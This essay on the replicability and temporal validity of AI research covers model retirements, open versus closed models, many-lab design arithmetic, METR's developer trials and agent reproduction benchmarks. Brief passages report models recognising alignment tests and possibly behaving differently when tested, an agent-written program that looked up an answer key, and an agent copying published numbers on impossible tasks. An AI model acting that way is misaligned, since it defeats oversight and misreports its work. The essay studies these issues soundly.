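OpenAI's policy mainly covers how much notice it gives before shutting down a model. The company promises at least six months for generally available models and at least three for specialized variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. It announced the GPT-4o shutdown only three months ahead, so either the six-month minimum does not cover that model or OpenAI did not keep to it. Some developers may be able to negotiate with the sales team to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

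The same snapshot can sometimes last longer with another host. OpenAI will withdraw the original GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, but Microsoft's Azure service will retire it on February 5, 2027, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn. Eight more weeks might be enough to complete a study that is nearly finished, but not one that is still recruiting teams.

None of these arrangements guarantees that an independent team can rerun a closed model several years later. Anthropic could make that possible by running preregistered replications on its stored models or by giving approved researchers temporary access to them. This would cost much less than keeping every model continuously available, but the replicators would still depend on the company whose model they were testing.

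### Open models and the models people use

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, as companies now offer them, are unsuitable for most research that evaluates models, compares them or explains their behavior. To generalize from an experiment, a researcher must assume that the model's past answers are informative about its future ones, but updates and retirements undermine that assumption.

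Their second objection is that a researcher who tests a commercial product can't tell whether its behavior comes from the language model or from the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it. For example, one product may refuse more requests than another because of a separate filter. This objection would apply even if closed models never changed.

Closed products also give researchers too little information about how the model produces its text. Suppose a camper in a story has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher may want to know whether the model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water". With an open-weight model, the researcher can read both probabilities. Asking a chatbot which word is more plausible is a different test, because a model has no direct access to its own probabilities.

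They accept two main exceptions. A closed model is good enough to show that something is possible, or to produce an answer that others can check, such as a mathematical proof. Closed models are also often the right choice for studying AI's effects on people, because hundreds of millions of people use them.

The second exception covers much of AI behavioral science. An experiment on a little-used open model doesn't show whether a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, however easily others can repeat it. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers and found that 34 had extended, or probably extended, their conclusions to untested models. Researchers who use an open model as a stand-in for a closed one risk the same mistake.

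A 2024 trial of a chatbot can accurately estimate how it affected its users that year, just as a survey can accurately describe a single election. Michaelov and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that it is unclear what anyone learns from research whose results are tied to one version of a closed model. Researchers who run such trials should state the version and dates in their conclusions, and they need stronger evidence before making claims about chatbots in general.

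Even when developers publish a model's weights, they often don't publish its training data, so researchers can't rule out that the model saw the test questions during training.

The choice of model should therefore depend on the claim. Researchers who want to explain how language models work should use open ones where they can. Those who study a commercial product have to test that product, but they can also run the same experiment on an open-weight model and archive both sets of answers. Angermeir and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison but did not test whether it makes studies easier to replicate.

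Later teams could then use the open model to check their experiments. If a new team gets the original result on the saved open model but a different result on the closed product's successor, the discrepancy is less likely to come from a mistake in the team's code or scoring and more likely to come from a real difference between the closed models.

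## Whether a result holds for the next model

A saved copy of an old model lets a later team confirm the original result. But most readers want to know whether the result applies to the model they use now, which usually did not exist when the researchers ran the study. Adding laboratories or preregistering the study does little to answer this question if every laboratory tests the same model.

### How findings go out of date

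*Knowledge Decays* (Munger, 2019) treats temporal validity as a form of external validity, the extent to which a finding holds outside the setting where researchers obtained it. Suppose economists have tested a job-training program in one town and want to predict its effect in another. They have to assume that the program is the same in both towns, that every kind of person in the second town also appears in the first, and that the towns don't differ in any important way beyond the characteristics the economists measured, such as age and income. They can then estimate the effect for each kind of person and reweight those estimates to match the second town's population.

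This method eventually fails if the second setting is the future, because the future contains things that did not exist in the past. Munger's example is censorship. Smartphones changed what censorship could achieve, but no study from before the mid-2000s could include a population that had them. More studies from the same period would have had the same gap. Munger calls this loss of relevance "knowledge decay" and argues that it is much faster for online behavior than for most subjects in social science.

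In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger applies the argument to a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In 2020, researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Instagram then made its feed much more algorithmic in the summer of 2021. By the time the experiments' results appeared in 2023, Munger considered the study "already historical."

*Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) replies that Munger's standard is too strict. Every causal claim depends on assumptions, including the claim that a light switch will work tomorrow as it did today, which people accept because they understand the mechanism. Much social change also comes from people adapting, which researchers can study. For example, companies have a strong incentive to tune their models to well-known benchmarks such as MMLU, and researchers now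 examine how this tuning affects what the scores mean.

The two sides also disagree about what to do in fields where findings quickly become outdated. Munger thinks rigorous causal studies can take too many resources there, and would put more effort into description, which is easier to keep current. Jang and colleagues would still run the causal studies, partly because researchers can learn from an effect after it has disappeared.

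Munger is right that no number of studies of existing models can guarantee anything about the next one. But results can become outdated quickly or slowly, and AI researchers are unusually well placed to measure how quickly. They can often run the same test on several generations of models in one afternoon, whereas nobody can rerun the 2020 experiment on the Instagram of 2015.

### A sample of one model

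Psychologists have long known a version of this problem. In 1973 Herbert Clark criticized language researchers who tested many people on a few words and drew conclusions about words in general. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, wrote that researchers still rarely accounted for the choice of stimuli in their analyses. For instance, a study of racial attitudes may show participants photographs of particular Black and white people. If the analysis ignores the variation between photographs, a significant result supports a conclusion about new participants who see the same photographs, but not about other photographs. Tal Yarkoni later argued that researchers make the same mistake with tasks, experimenters and research sites.

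*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that most researchers would distrust a brain-imaging study that compared five highly variable people with five others, yet many use equally few stimuli. In a trial of people using AI, the model is a stimulus, so a trial in which 16,000 people use one chatbot has a sample of one stimulus.

The comparison is imperfect because researchers don't draw models at random. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, makes a similar objection to the advice on stimuli. It argues that researchers should choose stimuli to make sure an effect occurs for the hypothesized reason, instead of assuming that a large set represents a wider population. So eight releases from two companies may provide much less information than eight separately developed models. The objection is also a reason to include pairs of models that differ in one known respect,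 such as a model before and after a stage of training.

### The arithmetic of testing more models

Suppose *K* laboratories each test the same *M* models, and *N* people in total take part, half of them with AI and half without. If the results are in standard deviation units, the variance of the average effect is

τₗ² / *K* + τₘ² / *M* + 4 / *N*.

Here τₗ and τₘ are the values of tau between laboratories and between models. The last term is sampling error, since each half of the participants contributes 2 / *N*. The formula ignores interactions, such as a model that helps students in one country more than in another.

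The table compares two designs, assuming for illustration that τₗ is 0.10 and τₘ is 0.15.

| Laboratories | Models | People | Standard error of the average effect | Typical error in predicting one new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 16,000 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 8 | 4,000 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The smaller project estimates the average effect across models about twice as precisely as the larger one, with a quarter of the people and laboratories. In the larger project, laboratories and sampling each add 0.00025 to the variance, while using a single model adds 0.0225, or about 98% of the total, so another 40 laboratories would make almost no difference to the precision.

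To predict the effect in one new model, researchers have to add τₘ² again, because the new model will differ from the average. The error therefore can't fall below 0.15, no matter how many models they have tested.

Analysts of the 40-laboratory project would also understate the uncertainty of any claim about AI models in general. They can't estimate τₘ from only one model, so they would calculate a standard error of about 0.022 from the other two terms. That figure is correct for the model they tested, but a general claim needs one nearly seven times as large. Even eight models give only a rough estimate of τₘ. If their true effects had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the researchers knew each effect exactly, the 95% confidence interval for τₘ would still run from about 0.10 to 0.31.

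The formula treats the next model as a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones, but successive models often follow a trend. Suppose an effect grows by 0.05 standard deviations with each release. The average of the past eight models lies 4.5 releases behind the next one, so it will underestimate the next model's effect by 0.225 standard deviations, more than the typical error of 0.17 in the table. Researchers can fit a line instead, but then they have to assume the trend will continue.

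### A gap that widened over four generations

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) show such a trend in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a study of how closely language models resemble people. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments with 208,021 participants, and measured how much probability each model gave to the responses that people had actually made. They then compared base models, trained only to predict text, with versions of the same models that had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

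Post-training made the models less human-like in almost every comparison. For the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, the average gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Meanwhile, the base models became more human-like with each generation.

The direction of the effect was the same in all four generations, but its size grew eightfold. A researcher who had tested only Qwen2 would have correctly measured a negligible gap and might have told other researchers to ignore it. The average of the first three generations, 0.06, is a poor forecast of the fourth, 0.16, while a straight line through those three gives 0.17. But this is one forecast, made with hindsight, for one model family, and the generations may differ in which model sizes had a base version to compare.

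Binz and colleagues could make this comparison because Qwen's older models are open-weight and researchers can still run them. They also chose models that differed in one known stage of training, which supports a claim about the cause far better than comparing unrelated models would.

### Reproducing papers in 2024 and 2026

In the AI replication games of 2024, 37% of the teams that had to leave the work to ChatGPT reproduced their article's results. Newer systems seem to do much better. In *Evaluating AI Coding Agents in Social Science Reproducibility*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested two coding agents, programs in which a language model edits files and runs code by itself. They ran each agent three times on SocSci-Repro-Bench, their benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 78.0% of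 the papers. The figures for Codex, using GPT-5.3-Codex, were 62.1% and 35.8%.

The 37% success rate from the games can't be soundly compared with the benchmark's 78.0%, which would suggest that AI's success rate doubled in about two years, or with its 35.8%, which would suggest no progress. The benchmark contains different articles, and except for ten tasks that test whether an agent notices missing data or code, it includes only results that came out identical when people ran the code three times. In the games, people gave ChatGPT its instructions and had seven hours, while the benchmark's agents worked alone. Alizadeh and colleagues also gave Codex extra instructions because it did not consistently repair broken code by itself. Unlike the games, the benchmark had no human-only group working on the same tasks.

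Changing the task slightly can also reverse part of the result. When the agents received the published paper along with its code and data, Claude Code's overall accuracy rose to 94.5%. But on the ten tasks that were impossible to reproduce, its accuracy fell from 100% to 63.3%, because it tended to copy the published number. The AI-led teams in the games also uploaded the article, so the version of the benchmark that includes the paper matches the games more closely.

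Two other projects are even harder to compare with the games. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods, but no code, from 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible. The three best agents got the sign of a coefficient right more than 85% of the time, and their estimates fell within the original 95% confidence interval more than 70% of the time. Most of their errors came from incomplete descriptions in the papers. GPT-5.4 did better in one software framework than in two others, largely because it processed much more text there.

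In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on 4,452 replication packages from five leading economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. A flag may indicate an error in the article, a missing file or a mistake by the workflow, so this count is not a success rate for AI. The researchers are still improving the workflow. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic. The project shows how much checking agents can now attempt, but it had no 2024 system as a baseline.

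These studies show that the 2024 figure no longer describes the best agents. Claude Code resolved every missing package and broken file path in the benchmark. But the studies don't show how much of the improvement came from the models. In a clean rerun, new AI-led and human-only teams would get the original 12 articles, the same seven hours and the same definition of success.

Reproduction is also an easier task than replication. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 19 claims that human teams had already retested with new data. The agents could design and run the analyses well but struggled to find suitable new data. Reproduction scores alone would not have predicted this difficulty.

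### Changing only the model

The drug-discovery company Deep Origin came much closer to a clean rerun. In its DO Challenge, an agent must find the best 1,000 of one million simulated positions of molecules in a protein. The agent may look up to 100,000 scores and submit three lists of 3,000 positions each. Its result is the share of the top 1,000 that appears on a list.

In 2025 Deep Origin's multi-agent system, Deep Thought, scored at most 33.5%, about the same as a human expert with the same ten-hour limit (33.6%). In 2026 the company kept the system's tools and structure fixed and replaced only the models that wrote and reviewed the code. With Claude Opus 5 writing the code, four runs scored between 53.4% and 92.2%. Even the lowest score beat the best 2025 result, so a single lucky run can't explain the improvement.

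But GPT-5.6 Sol never submitted an answer in four attempts with the same system. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that it was less capable than the models of 2025. When Deep Origin manually ran the unchanged code from one of the failed attempts, it scored 51.1%. In OpenAI's Codex software, the model completed both runs and scored 68.5% and 74.6%.

A protocol that suits an old model can fail with a new one, even if the new model is more capable. Keeping the software fixed isolates the effect of changing the model but may understate what the new model can do. Adapting the software gives a better estimate of the model's ability but makes it harder to tell whether a difference comes from the model or the software, so researchers should report both results.

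The rerun is a company's report on its own system, with only two to four runs per comparison. The challenge and some solutions had been public since April 2025, before any of the newer models were released, so those models may have trained on them. Deep Origin notes that Claude Opus 4.5, which also came out after April 2025, scored only 27.3% to 30.7%, so exposure alone does not guarantee a high score. But a later model may have trained on more discussion of the challenge than an earlier one did.

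Progress is harder to interpret when models and their supporting software change together. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, but with stronger supporting software. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The increase is large, and the 2.5% figure is badly out of date, but these results don't show how much the models alone contributed.

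METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026) examined 19 tests of whether models behave as intended and 36 tests of ability. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often by noticing that an environment looks fake. If a new model misbehaves less often than its predecessor on an old test, it may be better behaved, or it may have recognized the test. Rerunning the same test in more laboratories would not show which explanation is right.

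### METR's developer trial

In research on how AI affects people, the participants change along with the models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, discovered this when it tried to update a well-known result. That result came from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 developers working on software projects they had known for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or disallowed AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

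The title sensibly limited the claim to "Early-2025" AI. METR (2025) also wrote that it had worried readers might take the result to mean that AI tools were not useful in general, which its other research contradicted.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in total. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

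Neither saving is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the change since the first trial is clearer. On a logarithmic scale, the returning developers' result differs from the original by about 2.3 standard errors, assuming the two estimates are independent. This suggests a real change between the trials, though the tools did not necessarily cause it.

METR considers the new data an unreliable guide to the effect of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. METR thinks the estimates understate the benefit of AI because the missing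 developers and tasks were probably those that gained most from it.

An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speedup at 6%, with estimates from 5% to 25% depending on the tasks and developers. To explore possible selection effects, it deliberately used assumptions that favoured high speedups, so the 25% figure is not a best guess.

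More laboratories would not have solved METR's problem. If developers everywhere refuse to work without AI, 20 laboratories will all lose the same kinds of participants, and their agreement will make a biased estimate look reliable. The trial could measure the effect of AI well only while enough developers were still willing to work without it.

METR has since tried a design that avoids this difficulty. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had AI, and the researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

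The researchers chose the task, so participants could not hold back tasks they expected AI to help with most, and nobody had to work without AI. The design no longer measures the benefit of AI over no AI, but it directly compares two models. The pilot used one task, and the speedup may be quite different on others. In a many-team version, each laboratory could supply its own task and use the same two models.

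### Which claims last

A new model affects some claims much more than others.

| Type of claim | Example | What a new model changes |
|---|---|---|
| A named system did something | A system using Claude Opus 5 scored 92.2% on the DO Challenge | Nothing |
| A rate or effect for a named version | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 reproduced 78.0% of the papers | Nothing for that version, but the new model needs its own test |
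| A difference between two conditions | Post-training makes models less human-like | Often the size, and sometimes the direction |
| A finding about measurement | The method of extracting answers can change a test score | Usually little, though the size of the problem may change |
| AI cannot do something | No agent can complete most freelance projects | One adequate demonstration refutes it |

Claims that AI can't do something usually go out of date soonest, because models have been improving, while claims that it can do something last much longer. If a provider withdraws the model that succeeded, people may lose access to the ability for a while, but the model's success still shows that AI can do it.

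Differences between conditions are harder to classify. The effect of post-training on human-likeness kept its direction for four generations, while the effect of AI on METR's returning developers may have reversed within a year. Nobody has rerun enough findings to know which pattern is more common. A claim with a well-supported mechanism will probably hold up better than one based on a single average, because researchers can check whether the mechanism still operates in the new model.

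Findings about people do not always last longer than findings about models. People may respond to flattery in much the same way for decades, but many of METR's developers became unwilling to work without AI in about a year.

How long a finding needs to hold depends on its purpose. If a company must choose between two chatbots this month, a result that holds for only six months is good enough. A school system that plans to use one company's tutors for five years needs evidence from several generations of models, or a commitment to keep testing.

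### A study that registers its own reruns

Organizers can plan for the possibility that a result won't hold for later models by preregistering reruns together with the original study. Thomas and colleagues did part of this when they registered criteria for testing models that did not yet exist. A many-team study could go further by specifying when and how to repeat the experiment and which results would invalidate the original claim.

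The organizers would first limit the claim to named versions or a defined class of models. For a claim about a class, they would test several models from different companies, including an open-weight model whose files they keep. They would also register a trigger for each rerun, such as any of three named companies releasing a new default model during the next two years. Without a fixed trigger, researchers could wait for a model that gives the result they want.

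At each rerun, the laboratories would randomly assign new participants to the old model, the new model and, where possible, no AI. Testing the models at the same time keeps changes in the participants from being mistaken for differences between models. Once a provider has withdrawn the original model, the organizers can compare each new model with its predecessor and add up the differences. But the errors also accumulate. If four comparisons have independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.07, their total has a standard error of 0.14. The saved open-weight model stays the same throughout, so the organizers can use it to check the whole chain.

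In tests without human participants, the teams would run both the original protocol and one adapted to the new model. They would register in advance how much time and computing they could use for the adaptation, since otherwise they could keep changing the test until they got the old result again. They would also include private questions as difficult as the published ones, since a gain on the published questions alone would suggest that the new model had trained on them.

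The organizers also need a rule for deciding when a finding no longer holds. A good rule compares the rerun's effect with the smallest effect that would still support the claim, which the organizers register before the first experiment. This is better than relying on statistical significance, because a rerun with a small sample can be nonsignificant even if nothing has changed, and a very large sample can detect a significant difference from the original that is too small to matter.

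Suppose the original study found that AI raised performance by 0.40 standard deviations, and the organizers decided that an effect below 0.20 would be too small to justify the claim. A rerun with 1,600 people, half using the new model and half working without AI, would have a standard error of 0.05, ignoring differences between laboratories. The possible verdicts would be as follows.

| Estimate for the new model | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
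|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.45 | The finding holds |
| 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.32 | Undecided; collect more data |
| 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | The finding has expired for this model |

If the effect is still 0.40, a rerun needs about 780 people for an 80% chance of confirming it, far fewer than the 16,000 in the single-model example. One large project could therefore run an original study and many reruns instead.

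METR's trials illustrate the rule. Suppose the claim is that AI makes experienced developers slower, and any slowdown counts as support. Both later confidence intervals include zero, so the verdict for late-2025 tools would be "undecided." But both exclude the original estimate of a 19% slowdown, so that figure no longer holds. Selection probably biased the later estimates against AI, which makes it safer to reject the 19% figure.

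Repeated testing produces false alarms. If a sound finding has a 5% chance of failing any one rerun by chance alone, it has a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten. The organizers could require a second laboratory to confirm a failure before they declare that the finding no longer holds. If the two laboratories' errors are independent, this lowers the risk over ten reruns to about 2.5%. A few laboratories could do the routine reruns, and the full group would return only when the results were inconclusive or suggested a large change.

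Some reruns will never happen because money runs out or a provider refuses access. The organizers should therefore register a time limit, for example 12 months after the first new default model appears. Among the biomedical papers' closed models with known retirement dates, half retire within 538 days of publication, so a much longer limit would often leave no chance to test the old and new models together. If the limit passes without a rerun, the registry entry should change to "untested on current models," with the date and exact version of the last test. The entry should not say "expired," because the finding may still be true, and a reader who needs to rely on it can see which model to test next.

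## What it costs to coordinate many teams, in time, money and credit

Registered reruns work only if enough laboratories are ready when a new model appears. Psychologists have learned much of what they know about keeping laboratories ready from the Psychological Science Accelerator, a standing network whose members volunteer to run studies together.

### The Psychological Science Accelerator

Christopher Chartier, a psychologist at Ashland University, proposed the Psychological Science Accelerator in an August 2017 blog post calling for a "CERN for Psychological Science", after the European physics laboratory. By July 2018 the network had 346 laboratories in 53 countries, according to *The Psychological Science Accelerator* (Moshontz, Campbell and colleagues, 2018). A later talk abstract on the website World Wide puts its membership at over 1,400 people in more than 70 countries.

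A director runs the network from day to day, but committees make the main decisions by majority vote. When researchers propose a study, one committee checks whether the network could run it. Ten reviewers then comment on it, and the director asks the laboratories whether they would collect data. If the committee selects the study, other committees revise its methods, match it with laboratories, and help with ethics applications and translation. The lead authors rehearse the procedure and, where appropriate, record a demonstration video. These steps catch errors, but each one requires waiting for more people to reply.

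The laboratories mostly supply their own staff and participants, although researchers can bring grants. As a result, the network has avoided studies that need expensive equipment or are hard to run in many places, such as observations of small groups. Moshontz and colleagues acknowledge that every project uses resources the laboratories could have spent on other ideas. In a separate project, TISP Many Labs, each research group also pays for its own data collection and receives co-authorship in return, according to the project's *FAQ*. Spreading most of the cost over dozens of other budgets makes such projects look cheap.

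### The work that coordination adds

| Task | What makes it slow or expensive | Needed without human participants? |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting teams | Public calls, unsolicited emails, dropouts | Yes, but usually fewer teams |
| Ethics approval | Separate rules, forms and fees at each site | Usually not |
| Translation | Translating into each language and back again | Only for multilingual tests |
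| Training | Rehearsals and checks that procedures match | Very little |
| Data checks | Inconsistent units, names and file formats | Yes |
| Authorship | Tracking contributions and collecting approvals | Yes |

Ethics approval varies the most in time and cost. Baumgartner and colleagues report that some boards decide within days while others take many months, and that some charge more than $1,000. Changing the study can require another application. The design affects what the boards must approve and the translators must translate, and their objections can in turn change the design.

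In the first ManyBabies study, many laboratories reported infants' looking times in milliseconds although the template specified seconds. The analysts had to check 69 datasets by hand, and the network later built software that checks each file before a laboratory uploads it.

Vaidis, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Big Team Science*, surveyed 32 experienced managers of large collaborations about 75 possible problems. The managers most often gave the highest rating for both frequency and severity to funding, collaborators' availability, missed deadlines and keeping track of changes. Most respondents also co-wrote the paper, so the results summarize expert experience and don't come from a representative sample. The managers rated abandonment by the lead team as extremely severe but not very common. The survey probably underestimates how often projects collapse, because,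 as Vaidis and colleagues point out, most respondents had finished their projects.

### From the first call to publication

The Accelerator's first project, on how people in different parts of the world judge faces, appeared in a journal in 2021, more than three years after Chartier's call. Some of that time went into building the network, so later projects could be faster.

The Psychological Science Accelerator completed its COVID-19 studies quickly. It asked for proposals about the pandemic in March 2020 and chose three. The laboratories collected data from April to October, and the first of the three papers appeared in August 2021, about 17 months after the call. *The Psychological Science Accelerator’s COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* (Buchanan, Lewis and colleagues, 2023) described the combined data in February 2023. An existing network, online data collection and an urgent topic probably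 all helped speed up the work.

The Accelerator's newsletters show a slower pace for its ordinary projects. Eftekhari's *2026-January* (2026) reported that a study of how people favor members of their own group had finished collecting data from over 20,000 participants the previous month. The team was still writing the paper in July, according to Eftekhari's *2026-July* (2026). In January, another project was waiting for a journal to review its plan, which it had revised and resubmitted by July. Three others had passed selection by January but were still drafting their plans in July and were not yet accepting collaborators.

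None of the ten projects in the July newsletter appears to concern AI. Eftekhari's *2026-April* (2026) describes the three newest, which are about emotions, art and global crises. The April issue also advertised for 21 people to help validate an AI tool that assesses preregistrations, but this was a paid opportunity for members, not an Accelerator study.

The AI replication games ran from February to November 2024. The team released an early version of the results as a discussion paper at the beginning of 2025, but the journal article, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, did not appear until June 2, 2026, about 18 months after the last event. The accepted manuscript is dated March 26, 2026, so final production accounts for only about ten weeks of that delay.

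Commercial models can come and go in less time than this. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, lasted only about 16 months.

The following timeline is invented, but its stages are plausible for a Registered Report with human participants in several countries.

| Stage | Duration in months | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Design and recruitment of teams | 6 | 6 |
| Journal review of the plan | 6 | 12 |
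| Ethics approval, translation and training | 6 | 18 |
| Data collection | 3 | 21 |
| Data checks and planned analysis | 3 | 24 |
| Writing, co-authors' comments and journal review | 15 | 39 |

Suppose each model is available for 16 months after its release. If the organizers choose a newly released model in month 0, the provider will retire it two months before data collection begins in month 18. If they instead choose a new model in month 18, it will be six months old when they finish the analysis. If they post the results then, readers will have ten months to use the model. If they wait for the journal, the paper will appear five months after the model's retirement.

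The long preparation does much less harm if the preregistered plan contains a rule for choosing the model, such as using the default version of a named chatbot on the first day of data collection. The ethics applications should describe the same rule so that a new version doesn't automatically require new approvals. Some boards may still want to review the new version, since it could carry different risks.

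Laboratories could also apply for ethics approval while the journal reviews the plan. This might save several months, but the laboratories might have to return to their ethics boards for any change the reviewers request.

A study of model behavior without human participants can skip most of this preparation. The US, UK and Singapore institutes ran their Llama pilot in October and November 2024. An Accelerator project could easily take longer than that to get ethics approval alone.

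### Posting results early

In a large collaboration, posting a paper early requires agreement as well as speed, because every co-author needs a chance to object. One Accelerator project asked more than 450 collaborators to comment through a form that separated disagreements about the conclusions from disagreements about punctuation. The Many Smiles Collaboration allowed dissenters to publish a minority opinion alongside the paper. The project finished without major dissent, but Baumgartner and colleagues say the option calmed many arguments.

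An AI project could agree beforehand that a small group will post the preregistered analysis within six weeks of the last participant, with any dissent attached. The full paper, with its interpretation and exploratory analyses, could follow later. Mistakes may then become public before journal reviewers see them, so an analyst from another team should recompute the main results before posting.

### Credit and unequal terms

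Most contributors to these projects are credited by name in a very long author list. Publishing under a group name is simpler, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that many researchers gained little from it, particularly those in under-represented parts of the world. Some said that employers and funders ignored papers that did not list the researcher by name.

Credit can also arrive too late. Researchers who post a Registered Report on the preprint site PsyArXiv cannot update its list of contributors until the full manuscript is complete. The Accelerator now issues letters confirming what each person has done, which young researchers can show to employers, though a hiring committee may not know how to value them. AI projects could use the early report to name every contributor months before the final paper.

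*The Rise, Impact, and Imbalances of Big-Team Psychology* analyzed about three million articles from this century. Only 1.6% had ten or more authors, but research, news and policy documents mentioned them unusually often. Across all the articles, first authors tended to come from rich Western countries, and this imbalance was slightly greater in large teams. Big collaborations may therefore bring in participants from more countries without giving researchers there an equal share of the leadership.

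An ethics fee that is minor for a rich university can exclude a poorer laboratory, and AI studies add the price of subscriptions and model access. A central fund could cover these expenses, although Vaidis and colleagues warn of legal complications when laboratories spend money that a team in another country obtained. Some models are also unavailable in some countries, regardless of funding.

Researchers depend on AI companies for access to closed models. A company could help by offering free access or promising to keep a version running, but the contract should state that the company can't veto publication or choose which results to release. Organizers can reduce this dependence by using open-weight models to score answers or process data, even when they study a closed product. For a special issue on language models, *Psychological Science* requires fully reproducible methods and excludes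 work that relies on "black box commercial offerings" in its technical workflow.

### Networks, platforms and task libraries

In *The Benefits, Barriers, and Risks of Big-Team Science*, Patrick Forscher and colleagues argue that many of psychology's problems stem from giving the typical study too few resources. Pooling resources would help, but universities and funders still organize science around individual professors and their trainees. Much of this literature comes from people who run large collaborations. Nicholas Coles, for example, co-wrote that paper, the guide by Baumgartner and colleagues, and a 2022 *Nature* article titled "Build up big-team science". People who run collaborations give valuable practical advice, but they are not neutral judges of whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

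A standing network removes the need to recruit a new group of laboratories for every project. It can also run several studies in one session, so each participant who comes to the laboratory contributes to all of them. But someone has to maintain the network between projects. The talk abstract on World Wide lists other dangers, including a concentration of power, excessive caution, very large mistakes and financial collapse. For AI research, a smaller network of perhaps a dozen laboratories, with ethics approval already in place for a class of experiments, could respond to a new model much faster than hundreds of volunteers.

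Shared software makes each experiment easier to set up and copy. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source platform on which people and language models can take part in the same live experiment. A researcher can build an experiment without programming, make it public and let another team copy its exact configuration. The platform records transcripts and survey answers in a standard format, which would have prevented much of the trouble with the ManyBabies files.

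During the platform's 12-month public trial, 88 researchers created 597 experiments with 9,195 participants. That is about 15 participants per experiment, so many of the 597 were probably tests or small pilots. These figures measure use of the platform, not how much time or money it saved.

The platform also lets researchers change an AI agent's prompt or model while an experiment is running. This is useful in a pilot, but in a multi-lab study the organizers would have to lock these settings or record every change. Most of the developers work at Google or Google DeepMind, which makes AI models, but the platform supports other companies' models and outside teams can inspect the code. Researchers still have to obtain ethics approval themselves, and the platform doesn't give them access to new kinds of participants. If all the laboratories recruit through the same online service, adding laboratories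 provides little new information about how people differ.

A common library of tasks would save each team from designing and testing its own, but any flaw in the tasks would affect every team. The organizers of a many-design study should therefore share the software and data format but let each team choose its own tasks.

### AI agents in place of teams

A more radical way to cut the cost is to replace some of the human teams with AI agents. In November 2026, Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors posted the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 036* that 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories produced 936 studies in twelve weeks. Maier (2026) gives a fuller account in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the studies trained or examined small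 open-weight language models, so they resemble some of the work in a many-team study of model behavior.

The agents did some things that human researchers often fail to do. They reported support for the main hypothesis in only 22.6% of the studies, compared with the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found in ordinary psychology articles, although the two fields differ too much for a direct comparison. The agents also linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. They ran a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each.

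Cheap reviews were not always useful, however. Agents that read only the text of a paper found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 versions that had fixed or disclosed it. Checking was much more effective when agents ran the code. In one episode, an agent editor inspected the code of three submissions and found within 15 minutes that none of them supported its claims, including one whose program had looked up the answer key.

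Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research but contained far fewer new concepts. The claim about rigor needs qualifying, because in a blinded comparison with 202 human preprints, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. Two Gemini models rated the papers, so the comparison also depends on how well AI can judge research.

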